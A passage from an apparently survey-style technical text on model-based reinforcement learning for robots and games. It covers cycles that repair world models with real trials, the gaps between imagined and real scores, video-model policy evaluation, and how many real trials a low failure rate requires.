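Dreamer 4 found no diamond in 993 of the 1,000 test episodes. These episodes show where its own policy goes wrong, which the recordings do not, but it did not train on them. Hafner and colleagues list adding small amounts of corrective online data among the promising next steps.

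## Systems that return real trials to the model

A *repair cycle* is online imagination in slow rounds, like those Ha and Schmidhuber proposed. Each round adds recordings of the policy's real trials to the model's training data before the policy practices in the model again. A repair cycle would use Dreamer 4's 993 failed episodes, for example. Several robotics groups published such systems in 2026. Their success rates rose, in some cases a lot, but only one of the experiments shows how much of the rise came from repairing the model.

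### One cycle on a humanoid robot

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. Their world model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and predicts camera images, first learned from 16.5 hours of "play", recordings of the robot moving and handling things without a fixed task. The policy learned from scratch inside this model in 6.4-second episodes. Its reward came from a network that estimates whether an image looks like the demonstrated task.

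The cycle then ran as follows:

1. The policy found a flaw. When the hand moved into a lifting pose, the imagined box jumped into its grasp. The reward network counted this as progress, so the policy learned to make the pose without grasping anything.
2. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, where boxes don't jump.
3. They recorded the camera images and the commands. The new data paired the exploiting movements with their true outcome, which the play data had evidently not covered well enough.
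4. They retrained the model. Each time they took the version trained on play data and gave it 3,000 further updates on the play data plus all trials so far, with a fresh reward network.
5. The policy practised in the corrected model, and the search for flaws began again.

Another flaw let the hand pull the box towards itself from a distance. Amigo and colleagues ran seven rounds, each adding between 11 minutes and an hour of data, for a total of 4.4 hours. By the end, about a fifth of the model's data came from trials that targeted its weak points. That is twice the share of self-generated data that restored the offline DreamerV3 agents, though those agents worked in simulators on much simpler tasks.

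After the last of the seven rounds, the policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. Amigo and colleagues show the effect of the repair only in pictures, where the box no longer jumps. They give no success rate for a policy trained in the unrepaired model, so we can't tell how much the seven rounds contributed. A policy that only imitated 231 demonstrations did practically as well, succeeding in 7 of 10 attempts. The PPO algorithm succeeded once in 10 attempts after training in the same world model, so a repaired model doesn't guarantee a good policy.

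The researchers also looked for flaws themselves. A person wearing a headset controlled the imagined robot and noted where the predictions went wrong, and the team then collected more data there. This can find errors that the policy may miss because exploiting them wouldn't increase its reward, but only if the person notices them. The policy searches more thoroughly for errors that do increase its reward.

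Learning directly from the large model would take too much computation, so the system uses a smaller model to estimate how changes in the actions would change the outcome. During practice, the smaller model keeps training on rollouts from the large one. Those rollouts are imagined, so if the large model wrongly predicts that the box will jump, the smaller model learns the same error, and only the real trials between rounds can correct it.

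### From every episode to every few hundred trials

Sutton's Dyna updated its model after every real step. Updating this often is harder with neural networks and physical machines, and earlier systems used different intervals. BREMEN, by Matsushima and colleagues, collected data in only a few rounds and trained its policy in the model between them. DayDreamer, which Wu, Escontrela and colleagues presented in 2022, applied the Dreamer approach to physical robots, which learned from real interaction without a simulator. According to later robotics papers, its image model had limited expressive power, and systems of that generation often needed a separate model for each task.

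In *MOTO* (2023), Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues trained an agent first on recordings and then on new trials. After each new episode, the agent added it to its data and retrained both the world model and the policy. Throughout, it kept a MOPO-style penalty for ensemble disagreement and a term that held the policy close to successful recordings. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete several tasks from camera images alone, the agent reached final success rates of 100% and 90.5% on two datasets. DreamerV2, with the same recordings and the same number of trials, reached 77.5% and 13.5%.

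The comparison with DreamerV2 supports Rafailov and colleagues' view that an agent needs some caution even while it is collecting data to correct its model, but it doesn't isolate the value of new data, because both agents received it. Versions of MOTO without the disagreement penalty or without the imitation term did worse, and much worse on the harder dataset.

Today's robot models are much larger and are updated much less often. In World-VLA-Loop, one of the 2026 systems, adapting the world model to a task takes about 4 hours on eight high-end GPUs, and a full round of practice takes 25 to 35 hours. Retraining after every episode would leave the robot idle most of the time.

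### Three systems for general-purpose robot policies

World-VLA-Loop, VLAW and WoVR, all from February 2026, improve a *vision-language-action (VLA) policy*, a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the book cover", and outputs robot movements. Developers usually train such policies to imitate human demonstrations. The policies then fail in situations the demonstrations don't contain, and trial-and-error practice on a real robot requires someone to reset the scene after every attempt.

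All three systems use a video model as the world model. Given recent images and a short sequence of planned movements, it generates the images that should follow. The systems differ in what they do with the results.

In *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the world model also predicts whether the task has succeeded. The policy makes a group of imagined attempts from the same starting image, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. The new policy then runs on the real robot, and its successes and near-misses are added to the dataset. For the next round, the world model restarts from a version trained only on simulated robot tasks, and the policy from the imitation stage. A better result in the second round therefore isn't simply due to the policy having trained for two rounds.

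In *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the policy learns in a simpler way, by imitating successful attempts, both real and imagined. After each set of real trials, the system retrains the world model and generates 500 imagined attempts per task, and a vision-language model judges which attempts succeeded. The world model also learns from failed real trials. An imagined attempt can start from the same image as a real failure, so the policy can find a way to succeed where it had just failed.

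*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retrains the world model once, halfway through training. It also starts many imagined rollouts shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, instead of at the beginning of the task. Like MBPO's short rollouts, this leaves less time for errors to build up before that point.

| System and tasks | Trials for the world model | Success before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
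|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-VLA-Loop, placing a cup | 80–100 at first, later number not given | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| World-VLA-Loop, pushing a cube | 80–100 at first, later number not given | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| VLAW, five tasks on a robot arm | 50 per task in each round | 46.0% | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| WoVR, four groups of simulated tasks | 1,500 per group, then 1,000 | 40.5% | – | 69.5% |

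The WoVR figures come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, so WoVR's "real" trials took place in a physics simulator. The figures are for policies trained on a single demonstration per task. A policy trained on all the demonstrations started at 88.1% and reached about 96%.

VLAW's average covers stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. Drawing improved most, from 22% to 78%. (The abstract of *VLAW* gives the total gain as 39.2 percentage points, but its detailed results add up to 40.8.)

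In World-VLA-Loop's cube task, where a robot had to push a cube into a dustpan, the policy exploited errors in the world model. After imitation alone, the robot often pushed from an imprecise position. The first round of imagined practice reduced this problem but introduced another, as the policy learned to move in front of the cube. Liu and colleagues explain that the first world model didn't represent the spatial details of this movement accurately enough, so the movement was rewarded in imagination. Once recordings from this policy were added to the dataset, the second world model handled such cases better, and the next policy pushed more precisely.

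Real success on the cube task still rose from 8 to 12 out of 30 attempts in that first round. A policy can exploit the model in some situations and improve in others, so a higher success rate doesn't rule out exploitation.

### Better data or just more data

Success increased in every row of the table, but each round changed several things at once. Self-correction, in which the world model learns from data collected by a newer policy, was only one of these changes. The policy was also trained in imagination, and the world model received more data.

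World-VLA-Loop has no control that separates them, and its real tests are small. Across the two tasks, the robot succeeded in 12 of 60 attempts before imagined practice, 23 after the first round and 31 after the second. The improvement from 12 to 31 is hard to attribute to chance. But the repaired model can account for only the increase from 23 to 31, and two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in ten.

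In another ablation, Liu and colleagues removed all near-misses, such as attempts where the gripper closed just beside the cup, from the world model's training set. On two simulated tasks and one set of real ones, the share of videos with the correct outcome fell from 90–92% to 54–66%. A model trained only on successes tended to predict success. But removing the near-misses also made the dataset smaller, so the drop doesn't come purely from a lack of failures.

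VLAW has a stronger control, a policy that Guo and colleagues trained on only the successful real trials, with the same number of trials and no world model. Its success rate was 64.8% after one round and 75.2% after two, so imagination added 9.6 and then 11.6 percentage points. Each figure comes from 250 attempts, so the 11.6-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The imagined attempts therefore helped, but this comparison doesn't show how well they would have worked with a world model that never saw the policy's own trials.

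Guo and colleagues replayed recorded movements in two versions of the world model and checked 50 clips in which the robot touched an object. The first version had trained on expert demonstrations from the five tasks, and the second had also trained on the policy's trials.

| Real outcome | Predicted correctly, demonstrations only | Predicted correctly, with the policy's trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 successes | 28 | 26 |
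| 20 failures | 9 | 19 |

The model trained without the real trials predicted success for 11 of 20 grasps that had failed, so a policy practising in it would have learned from many grasps that don't hold. The model trained with them made this error only once. This is the most direct measurement of repair in any of these papers, although the second model again had more data as well as different data.

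Jiang and colleagues kept the amount fixed. On two of LIBERO's task groups, they compared world models that differed in how many trajectories they had trained on and which policy had produced them:

| Training data for the world model | Average success of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 trajectories from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 trajectories from the original policy | 77.5% |
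| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

A thousand additional trajectories from the original policy raised success by 1.7 points, while a thousand from the improved policy raised it by 6.7. We would expect this from Ross and Bagnell's guarantees, because the improved policy visits states that the original rarely reached. The training curves also fit this explanation. Before the update, success in imagination kept rising while success in the simulator lagged behind, and afterwards the two moved closer together.

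The comparison has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues report one number per task group and do not show how much results varied across runs. The advantage was 6.4 points on one group but only 3.6 on the other. If the second stage also gave the policy more imagined practice, that would explain part of the gain.

In this experiment, the full method improved on imitation by 32.5 points. Offline imagination with the first world model, trained only on the original policy's trajectories, accounted for 25.8 of them, and self-correction added a useful 6.7 more. The proportions could be quite different for a policy that starts out worse or changes more during practice.

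The same is true of WoVR's results on physical robots, which involved no repair. To save effort, Jiang and colleagues skipped the second collection and instead recorded trials from versions of the policy saved at different points of its imitation training, to make the data more varied. Average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one. The equal-data comparison therefore exists only in simulation, and there is none for VLAW and World-VLA-Loop, the two systems whose models were repaired with physical trials.

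### Detecting false predictions during practice

A repair cycle reveals an error only after the policy has learned to rely on it. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to catch false predictions while the policy is still training. They adapted their world model from WoVR's, trained it once and then kept it fixed.

They train a separate detector on recorded movements. The world model predicts the next eight images for each movement, and the researchers compare these with the real images by content, depth, motion and picture quality. The result is a score between 0 for a good prediction and 1 for a bad one. The detector learns to estimate this score without seeing the real images, which don't exist during imagined practice. The reward R for each stretch of eight images then becomes

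R × (1 − αH)

where H is the detector's score and α sets the strength of the deduction. With α = 0.3, a false success with a score of 0.9 still earns 0.73 instead of 1.

The effect of the deduction depends on the other attempts in the group, because the method subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight imagined attempts succeed, one genuinely with a score of 0.1 and one falsely with a score of 0.9. Without the deduction, both get a training weight of 1.62. With it, the genuine success gets 1.90 and the false one 1.30. But if the false success is the only success in its group, it gets a weight of 2.47 with or without the deduction, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the deduction. The method can therefore shift learning towards more believable successes when the group contains any, but it doesn't protect a policy that succeeds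 only by exploiting the model.

The detector did well in a small test. People labelled 50 predictions and marked 18 as false. In about 94% of all possible pairs of one false and one sound prediction, the detector gave the false one the higher score. A score based on picture quality alone did so in only 31% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The false predictions tended to look slightly better than the sound ones, so a person skimming the videos for blurry images would have missed them.

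These 50 predictions came from movements for which real images existed. A policy trained against the model for a long time may produce movements unlike any of them, and the test doesn't measure how the detector performs on those.

In LIBERO, the detector raised average success from 60.9% to 63.7% across three task groups. Success rose by 8.0 points in one group and 2.6 in another but fell by 2.4 in the third, where a stronger deduction with α = 1 would have raised it by 2.2. Chen and colleagues found this by testing different values of α in the simulator, much as Ni and colleagues had tuned NEUBAY. On a real G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for their version of WoVR and 27 for imitation alone. They call this evidence preliminary, and the three-success lead over WoVR could easily be chance.

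HaWMPO's model never changes, so its false predictions remain at the end of training. Engineers could use high scores from the detector to choose which movements to try on the real robot, as the first step in repairing the model, but HaWMPO doesn't do this.

### What repair can miss

As in the earlier examples, real trials correct the model only in the states they visit. For the robot systems, this limit is an inference from how they work, because none of the papers tested whether predictions also improved in states the new policy avoids. WoVR's equal-data comparison supports the inference indirectly, since trajectories from the wrong policy helped little.

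The gap is worse for errors that make the model too pessimistic, as in Sutton's maze with the unnoticed shortcut. VLAW's policy learns only from successful attempts. If the model wrongly predicts that a good movement will fail, that attempt is left out of the training data, and the policy becomes less likely to try the movement in reality. In the replay test, the repaired model predicted failure for 4 of 30 real successes, compared with 2 before the repair. That increase is too small to mean much, but the cycle did not reduce false failures even though it removed nearly all the false successes.

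Each repair also starts a new search, in which the policy may find another flaw. The humanoid robot needed seven rounds, and the amount of new data per round grew to an hour in the fifth before falling to 26 minutes in the seventh. Amigo and colleagues don't count the exploits in each round, so we can't tell whether exploits became rarer or the team stopped because the policy was good enough. World-VLA-Loop documents one exploit and its repair, but no further round. The evidence that new policies find new flaws therefore comes from a few examples, and nobody has measured how quickly the flaws run out.

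Fitting the model to new trials can also make it worse at predicting what it already predicted well. The designers take precautions against this: VLAW mixes the large dataset from the model's original training into every update, Amigo and colleagues keep all the play data, and World-VLA-Loop goes back to its pretrained model for each update. But none of them tested the model on its earlier data before and after an update, so the harm from updating and the benefit of these precautions are both unmeasured.

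Rafailov and colleagues describe a related problem with some offline methods, including COMBO when it learns from images. These methods store imagined experience in the model's internal representation. Retraining changes that representation, so the stored experience no longer fits the model. Such methods had very low success rates on most of MOTO's robot-arm tasks. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is the reason but call the explanation speculative.

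Wrong success labels are the best measured of these limits. In VLAW, people judge the real trials, but the vision-language model judges the imagined ones. Guo and colleagues compared the model's answers with human labels on 40 attempts. When asked directly whether the task had succeeded, it answered "yes" for 15 of the 22 successes, but also for 8 of the 18 failures. At that rate, 500 imagined attempts would yield about 290 labelled as successes, and the policy would be trained to imitate the 100 of them that were failures. VLAW therefore accepts an attempt only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false successes.

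World-VLA-Loop's built-in judgement matched the real outcome in 94% of 50 samples for the cup but only 78% for the cube, the task in which the policy had moved in front of the object. A general vision-language model was less accurate than the built-in judgement in all three comparisons. It was right in 84% of cases against 88% on one simulated task, 58% against 90% on another, and 84% against 94% on a set of real tasks.

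More trials don't fix a faulty judge unless someone also checks its labels. Even if the world model predicts every image correctly, the policy will learn the wrong behavior if the judge accepts a cup placed beside the plate instead of on it. VLAW trains its judge on human labels only in the first round. In the second round, the judge has to assess a policy that behaves differently and makes different mistakes, and Guo and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy separately for that round.

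## What scores inside the model reveal about real performance

Even a judge that labels every imagined attempt correctly measures success in the world model, not in reality. Developers still want to rely on these scores because they require only computing time and could help decide when to stop training, which policy to keep, or whether a robot is ready for release. Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom experiment showed that such scores can be very misleading, but its model was small and frozen. A newer study tracked scores in both the model and the real games while the model was repeatedly corrected with data from those games.

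### A policy trained on long imagined games

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy for a battle game in which two teams of five heroes fight along three lanes lined with towers. A team wins by destroying the other side's main building, and a game can last 6,000 time steps. The policy controls all five heroes of one team and plays against a policy that comes with the game.

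The world model has only 660,000 parameters and works with the position, health and other properties of all 206 units rather than with images. Every update to the policy comes from imagined games of 1,400 steps, far longer than the 16 steps DreamerV3 imagines. Recordings of real games are used to retrain the model, and the results of those games determine which version of the policy to keep.

Kieto trains the model and the policy continuously and at the same time. A quarter of each batch for the model comes from the current policy's hundred most recent games, and the policy switches to a new version of the model about every seven minutes. Alongside this training, another program tests each updated policy in 60 real games on each side. The table shows how often successive versions of the policy won real games as "radiant", one of the two sides.

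| Version | Real games won as radiant |
|---|---|
| Short imagined games, the game's own reward | 0% |
| Long imagined games, reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More processors for training the policy | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience points, other rewards adjusted | 33.7% |
| Continuous retraining of the model | 53.0% |
| No penalty for dying, and an anchor policy | 70.2% |

These were separate experiments of different lengths, so the steps between rows only roughly estimate what each change contributed. Kieto attributes the largest step to the smaller reward for experience points, which heroes collected too easily in the model. The model still made that false prediction after the change, but heroes gained less reward from it.

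### Collapses that the imagined scores missed

Without the anchor policy, training collapsed repeatedly. Two runs improved to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. The system went back to an earlier version after each of the nine collapses. A lower learning rate made each update about a third as large, but performance still collapsed in just as few updates.

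Kieto compared several measures with real wins during the collapse of the slower run:

| Measure | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Imagined reward | 0.23 |
| Imagined experience points | 0.29 |
| Imagined deaths | 0.16 |
| Imagined towers | −0.10 |
| Randomness of the policy | −0.37 |
| Real kills | 0.84 |
| Real deaths | 0.82 |

The policy was learning to avoid fights. In real games, its kills, deaths and wins all fell, and more games reached the time limit without a winner. Its imagined scores still rose steadily, because each death reduced the reward and experience points gained safely were rewarded too highly.

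The correlations come from one run and cover only a handful of measures, so another quantity inside the model might have correlated more strongly. Measuring real kills and deaths also requires real games, although perhaps fewer than measuring results does, because each game has only one result while the final policy's heroes averaged about 9 kills and 31 deaths per game. How to interpret a change in these counts is less obvious, since fewer deaths would normally suggest improvement but here accompanied the collapse.

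### The anchor policy and the untouched games

The anchor is the policy with the best record in real games so far. During training, Kieto adds a penalty of 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the anchor and the current policy. Dreamer 4 uses the same weight, but its reference is always the cloned policy.

Kieto's version of the divergence grows as the new policy abandons actions that the anchor often takes. Suppose the anchor attacks half the time and otherwise retreats. If the new policy attacks a quarter of the time, the divergence is 0.14; if it attacks 1% of the time, the divergence is 1.61. This version therefore suits failures in which the policy stops attacking.

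In single-run tests, the anchor prevented the collapse, while removing the penalty for dying only delayed it by about ten updates. With both changes, training ran for 69 updates without a reset, and the anchor changed four times.

Choosing the best of many policies by their real results also creates a bias, because luck inflates the best score. If twenty policies each have a 50% chance of winning any game, and each plays 60 games with independent results, the highest observed win rate will on average be about 62%. A developer who reports that figure as the chosen policy's performance will overstate its true win rate by about 12 percentage points.

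To avoid this, Kieto used separate sets of games, each defined by random seeds that fix the game's chance events. It used one set of 60 games per side for routine checks. A candidate that did well there played 300 new games per side, and became the anchor only if it won at least nine more games as radiant than the old anchor. Kieto used two further sets of 300 games per side only for reporting.

The bias appeared when policies were tested on untouched games. The policy that looked best before continuous retraining began won 45% of the routine games but 34% of the untouched ones. The final anchor won 74% of the games used to select it and 421 of 600 untouched radiant games (70.2%, 95% interval 66.4% to 73.7%).

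The result comes from a single-author preprint that used one opponent and ran the full method once. The final anchor was also the best of the 13 policies Kieto tried on the first untouched set, so selection may have inflated its score there. It won 69.3% on the second set, where this concern doesn't apply.

The result is also weaker than it sounds. The game heavily favors radiant, which wins every time when the built-in opponent plays itself. Kieto's policy won 70% of its games from that side, took more than twice as long to win as the built-in opponent did, and won none from the other side. The project used about 46,000 real games, some 38,000 of them to choose among policies. At one minute per trial, a robot would have to run nonstop for 32 days to complete that many. The experiment shows that long imagined games can train a policy that wins real ones, but not that they save real trials.

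### Errors on the policy's own games

On the original recordings, the first world model predicted about the right number of tower falls, and 71% of the falls it predicted happened. Kieto then tested it on 100 games played by the final policy, which were not in any model's training data. In those games, it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred, and only 29% of the falls it predicted happened. Its forecasts of hero and tower health 200 steps ahead were less accurate than assuming no change.

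The continuously retrained model predicted 1.16 times the real number of tower falls on the same games, with 52% correct. To test how this improvement affected real play, Kieto froze both models and trained the same starting policy in each, with two runs per model. The starting policy won 53% of its real radiant games. It won 49.0% after forty updates in the old model and 58.2% after forty in the retrained model.

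The 9.2-point difference has a 95% interval of 3.5 to 14.7 points. This interval is based on the 600 games behind each figure, but each model had only two training runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The retrained model had also learned from thousands of additional games, so this comparison, unlike Jiang and colleagues' equal-data test, doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of more data. Still, the gain is roughly similar in size to their 6.7 points, though the systems are very different.

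Retraining did not make the model accurate everywhere. Kieto counted individual kinds of event in the retrained model and compared them with how the policy plays real games:

| Event | Predicted number ÷ real number | Trained policy in real games | Built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | takes 10.0 towers per game | 6.2 |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | dies 3.3 times per kill | 0.8 |
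| Stuns | 0.17 | stuns before 7% of kills | 26% |
| Heals | 0.91 | reaches 0.13 allies per heal | 0.83 |

(The ratio for tower falls differs from the 1.16 above because Kieto used shorter stretches of play here.)

The policy is good at taking towers, which the model predicts in about the right numbers, and poor at coordinated fighting, which the model represents badly. A correct total can mislead, though. The model predicts nearly the right number of heals, but only 3% of them coincide with a real one, so a policy has little chance to learn when healing helps.

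Kieto infers that a policy's skills are limited by how well the model represents each part of the game. This is plausible but untested. The policy already played in this style before continuous retraining began, and it casts abilities at the same rate as the opponent even though the model predicts twice as many casts as it should. A direct test would be to improve how the model represents stuns and hero deaths, then check whether the policy starts to use them.

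### A proposed early warning

Kieto found no useful alarm inside the model. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, a preprint by an independent researcher, claims to have one for DreamerV3. The task is AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and receives almost no reward until it reaches the goal. These are averages over five runs:

| Real steps | Imagined reward | Reward in stored real data | Gap | KL term |
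|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.098 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.392 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 0.788 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 1.182 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 1.470 | 0.15 |

By the end, imagined reward was 50 times the reward in the stored data, while the agent's return in real tests stayed below 0.05. In runs with frequent rewards, the gap never exceeded 0.05. Khassanov concludes that rare rewards are the root cause because they give the agent too few real examples to correct a false prediction of reward.

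Khassanov proposes the KL term in the world model's training loss as a warning. This term measures how far the code DreamerV3 predicts for the next observation is from the code it computes when that observation arrives. Khassanov reports that the term collapses about 50,000 steps before the gap opens, with a correlation of −0.91, and suggests intervening when it drops below 0.5.

The published averages don't support this. If the values change evenly between rows, the gap passes 0.1 just after 100,000 steps, and Khassanov would start another countermeasure at that level. The KL term doesn't pass 0.5 until about 150,000 steps, so with these two thresholds the alarm would come about 50,000 steps late.

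The high correlation is weak evidence too, because the KL term and the gap both change steadily during training. Across the six rows, the KL term correlates with the gap at −0.86, but the number of training steps correlates with it more strongly, at 0.99. The KL term also normally falls as a model learns to predict well, so an alarm based on it could go off when nothing is wrong. Checking how the KL term behaves in the runs with frequent rewards would be a good test of this.

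Khassanov's claim doesn't contradict Kieto's finding, because DreamerV3 computes the KL term on real observations from the replay buffer. Chen and colleagues' loss-ratio trigger also depends on real episodes. The gap between imagined and real rewards looks like the more useful signal. An agent that imagines a reward of 1.5 while its real data average 0.03 clearly has a problem, at least if those data include its own recent trials. For an offline learner, the stored rewards show how well whoever collected the data performed, so a large gap could mean that the learned policy is better.

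Khassanov also proposes three countermeasures and says that together they would reduce the gap about 14-fold. That figure is a calculated prediction, not a training result.

### When predicted and real returns agree

Predicted returns can be close to real ones. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found only small differences between the two on Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing itself upright. They ran ten test episodes with each of three separately trained agents.

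Dream-MPC plans at decision time. A policy proposes five short sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the return of each. The planner then adjusts the actions slightly in the direction that increases the predicted return, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting state.

Spieler and Behnke suggest that the scores agree because the predictions extend only 15 steps and replanning at every step limits the effect of errors. The limited search may also help, because trying fewer possibilities gives the planner fewer chances to find one that the model wrongly scores highly. For each action, this version evaluates the model 75 times, compared with 120,000 times for PlaNet, an older planner that samples its candidates at random. The agents also kept collecting real data during training, which could correct errors in their models.

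Acrobot has a single control, and Spieler and Behnke caution that the models may be less accurate on other tasks. The result shows that imagined scores can be close to real ones under favorable conditions. A developer can't tell from it whether those conditions hold for a new task, since finding that out required real returns.

On a harder task, a running dog with 38 controls, Spieler and Behnke found a better warning signal than any of Kieto's imagined measures. They measured how much the value estimates of the agent's five critics differed during each episode. The rank correlation between this disagreement and the episode's return was −0.93 when the policy acted alone, −0.88 with a sampling-based planner, and −0.80 with Dream-MPC, so episodes with more disagreement usually had lower returns.

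The critics made these estimates in states that the agent reached in the test environment. Their disagreement could therefore help detect that a robot is performing badly when nobody is scoring it, but only once the robot has been allowed to act. The disagreement was also less closely related to the error in the value estimates, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.68.

In another test on the dog, Spieler and Behnke used one agent's critics to evaluate a much stronger agent's policy. The critics had been trained without a planner, apparently on data that contained no actions leading to high returns. They predicted almost the same low value for every episode. Selection by internal scores would have rejected the better policy, and only running that policy in real trials would have revealed the mistake.

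### Testing policies in a video model

Kieto's policy had trained in the same model that scored it. A model's scores may be less biased for a policy that learned elsewhere, because no search has adapted that policy to the model's errors. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using robot policies that had learned from human demonstrations.

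Choromanski and colleagues adapted Veo 2, a video-generation model, to serve as the world model for a robot with four cameras. The policy acts in this model for eight seconds, and people then judge whether the imagined attempt succeeded. The researchers compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in the model and on real hardware. Including additional tests in altered scenes, they ran more than 1,600 real trials.

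The model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones. However, the predicted rates were lower. A developer could use the model to choose between two versions but not to state how often either one succeeds.

Choromanski and colleagues measure ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, they find the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 70%, 60% and 30%, and the model predicts 50%, 55% and 20%. The model swaps the best two, whose real rates differ by 10 percentage points, and ranks the third correctly, so the mean maximum rank violation is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.07. All three predictions are too low, but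 that doesn't affect this measure.

The team also tested unfamiliar situations. An image generator edited a photograph of the table to add a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. The video model started from the edited image, and the team recreated the scene with real objects to check its predictions. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and the new objects most. The rank violation was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86.

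That correlation is based on only four kinds of change. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate at least as strongly about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Comparisons between policies also worked less well with new objects, because all the policies mostly failed.

Whether a world model overestimates or underestimates success seems to depend on the model and its data. Guo and colleagues' model, when trained only on expert demonstrations, predicted success for more than half of the grasps that failed in reality. Choromanski and colleagues' model underestimated success overall. Their study doesn't show that it would still do so, or still rank policies correctly, if the policies were trained inside it. Such policies could learn to exploit errors seen in the study, such as objects appearing from nowhere while the gripper is working.

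### Looking for dangerous behavior

Choromanski and colleagues also used the video model to search for unsafe actions that would be hard to stage in reality. A language model helped them select scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. They then ran the best policy in the video model and looked for harmful behavior.

In one imagined scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

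This is a good use of imagined trials, because a predicted failure can guide a small, careful real test. But the study gives only examples. It doesn't report how often predicted dangers were false alarms or how often the model missed real ones, so an imagined scene in which nothing goes wrong is hard to interpret.

Tests in a world model can miss dangers when the model does not respond to a relevant condition. In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026), a DreamerV3 policy for a simulated walking robot scored about 650 at a friction of 0.5 but about 200 at 0.1. The imagined rollouts started from five observations on the slippery floor, yet a measure of how the imagined body moved hardly changed with friction, so a test in this model would have missed the cause of the drop.

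Information about a danger can also fade from a model's internal state as it imagines further ahead. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam used a driving simulator to train a detector that judged from the world model's internal state whether an obstacle was present. They then compared its scores for pairs of states, one with an obstacle and one without. When the states included current observations, the detector scored the one with the obstacle higher in 85% of pairs. After 15 imagined steps this fell to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that longer imagined tests may gradually stop testing for the obstacle.

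A direct way to judge a test environment is to act on its predictions and observe the consequences. The AI company Reka proposes a benchmark based on this idea, *WorldModelGym*, which measures how useful a model's predictions are for real-world decisions. Like Choromanski and colleagues' validation, the benchmark needs real outcomes.

### How many real trials a low failure rate requires

Suppose a company wants to show that its robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be

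(1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.001, this probability falls to 5% after about 2,995 trials. The company therefore needs roughly 3,000 real trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the company needs about 4,740 trials in total. At two minutes per trial, including the time to reset the scene, 3,000 trials take 100 hours.

Smaller tests support much weaker claims. Eighty trials without failure, one for each combination in Choromanski and colleagues' main test, would only put the failure rate below 3.7%. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, since three thousand runs on the same dry floor provide little evidence about the failure rate on a wet one.

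A million imagined trials cannot replace the 3,000 real ones. If none of them fails, they show that the failure rate *in the model* is below about 3 in a million. The real failure rate differs from the rate in the model by the model's error, and running more imagined trials does not reduce that error.

Suppose the charger robot meets a wet floor on one trip in 50 and falls on half of those trips, or 1% of all trips. Its model has learned only from dry floors and never predicts a fall. The million imagined trips all succeed because every one of them contains the same mistake. Three hundred real trips would have a 95% chance of including at least one fall.

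Imagined trials can still make real ones more informative. Suppose a company runs 100 real trials of a robot, and it succeeds in about 80% of them. The standard error of that success rate is 4 percentage points. The company can repeat each trial in the model from the same starting scene, measure how the real and imagined outcomes differ, and use that difference to correct the success rate from a much larger number of imagined trials. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4 points, which would otherwise take about 278 real trials.

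The correlation has to hold from trial to trial. A model that ranks eight policies correctly by average success may still be wrong about which individual attempts fail. The method also helps little with rare failures. If none of the 100 real trials fails, the company can't check whether the model would have predicted a real failure.

### Spending a few real trials on choosing a model

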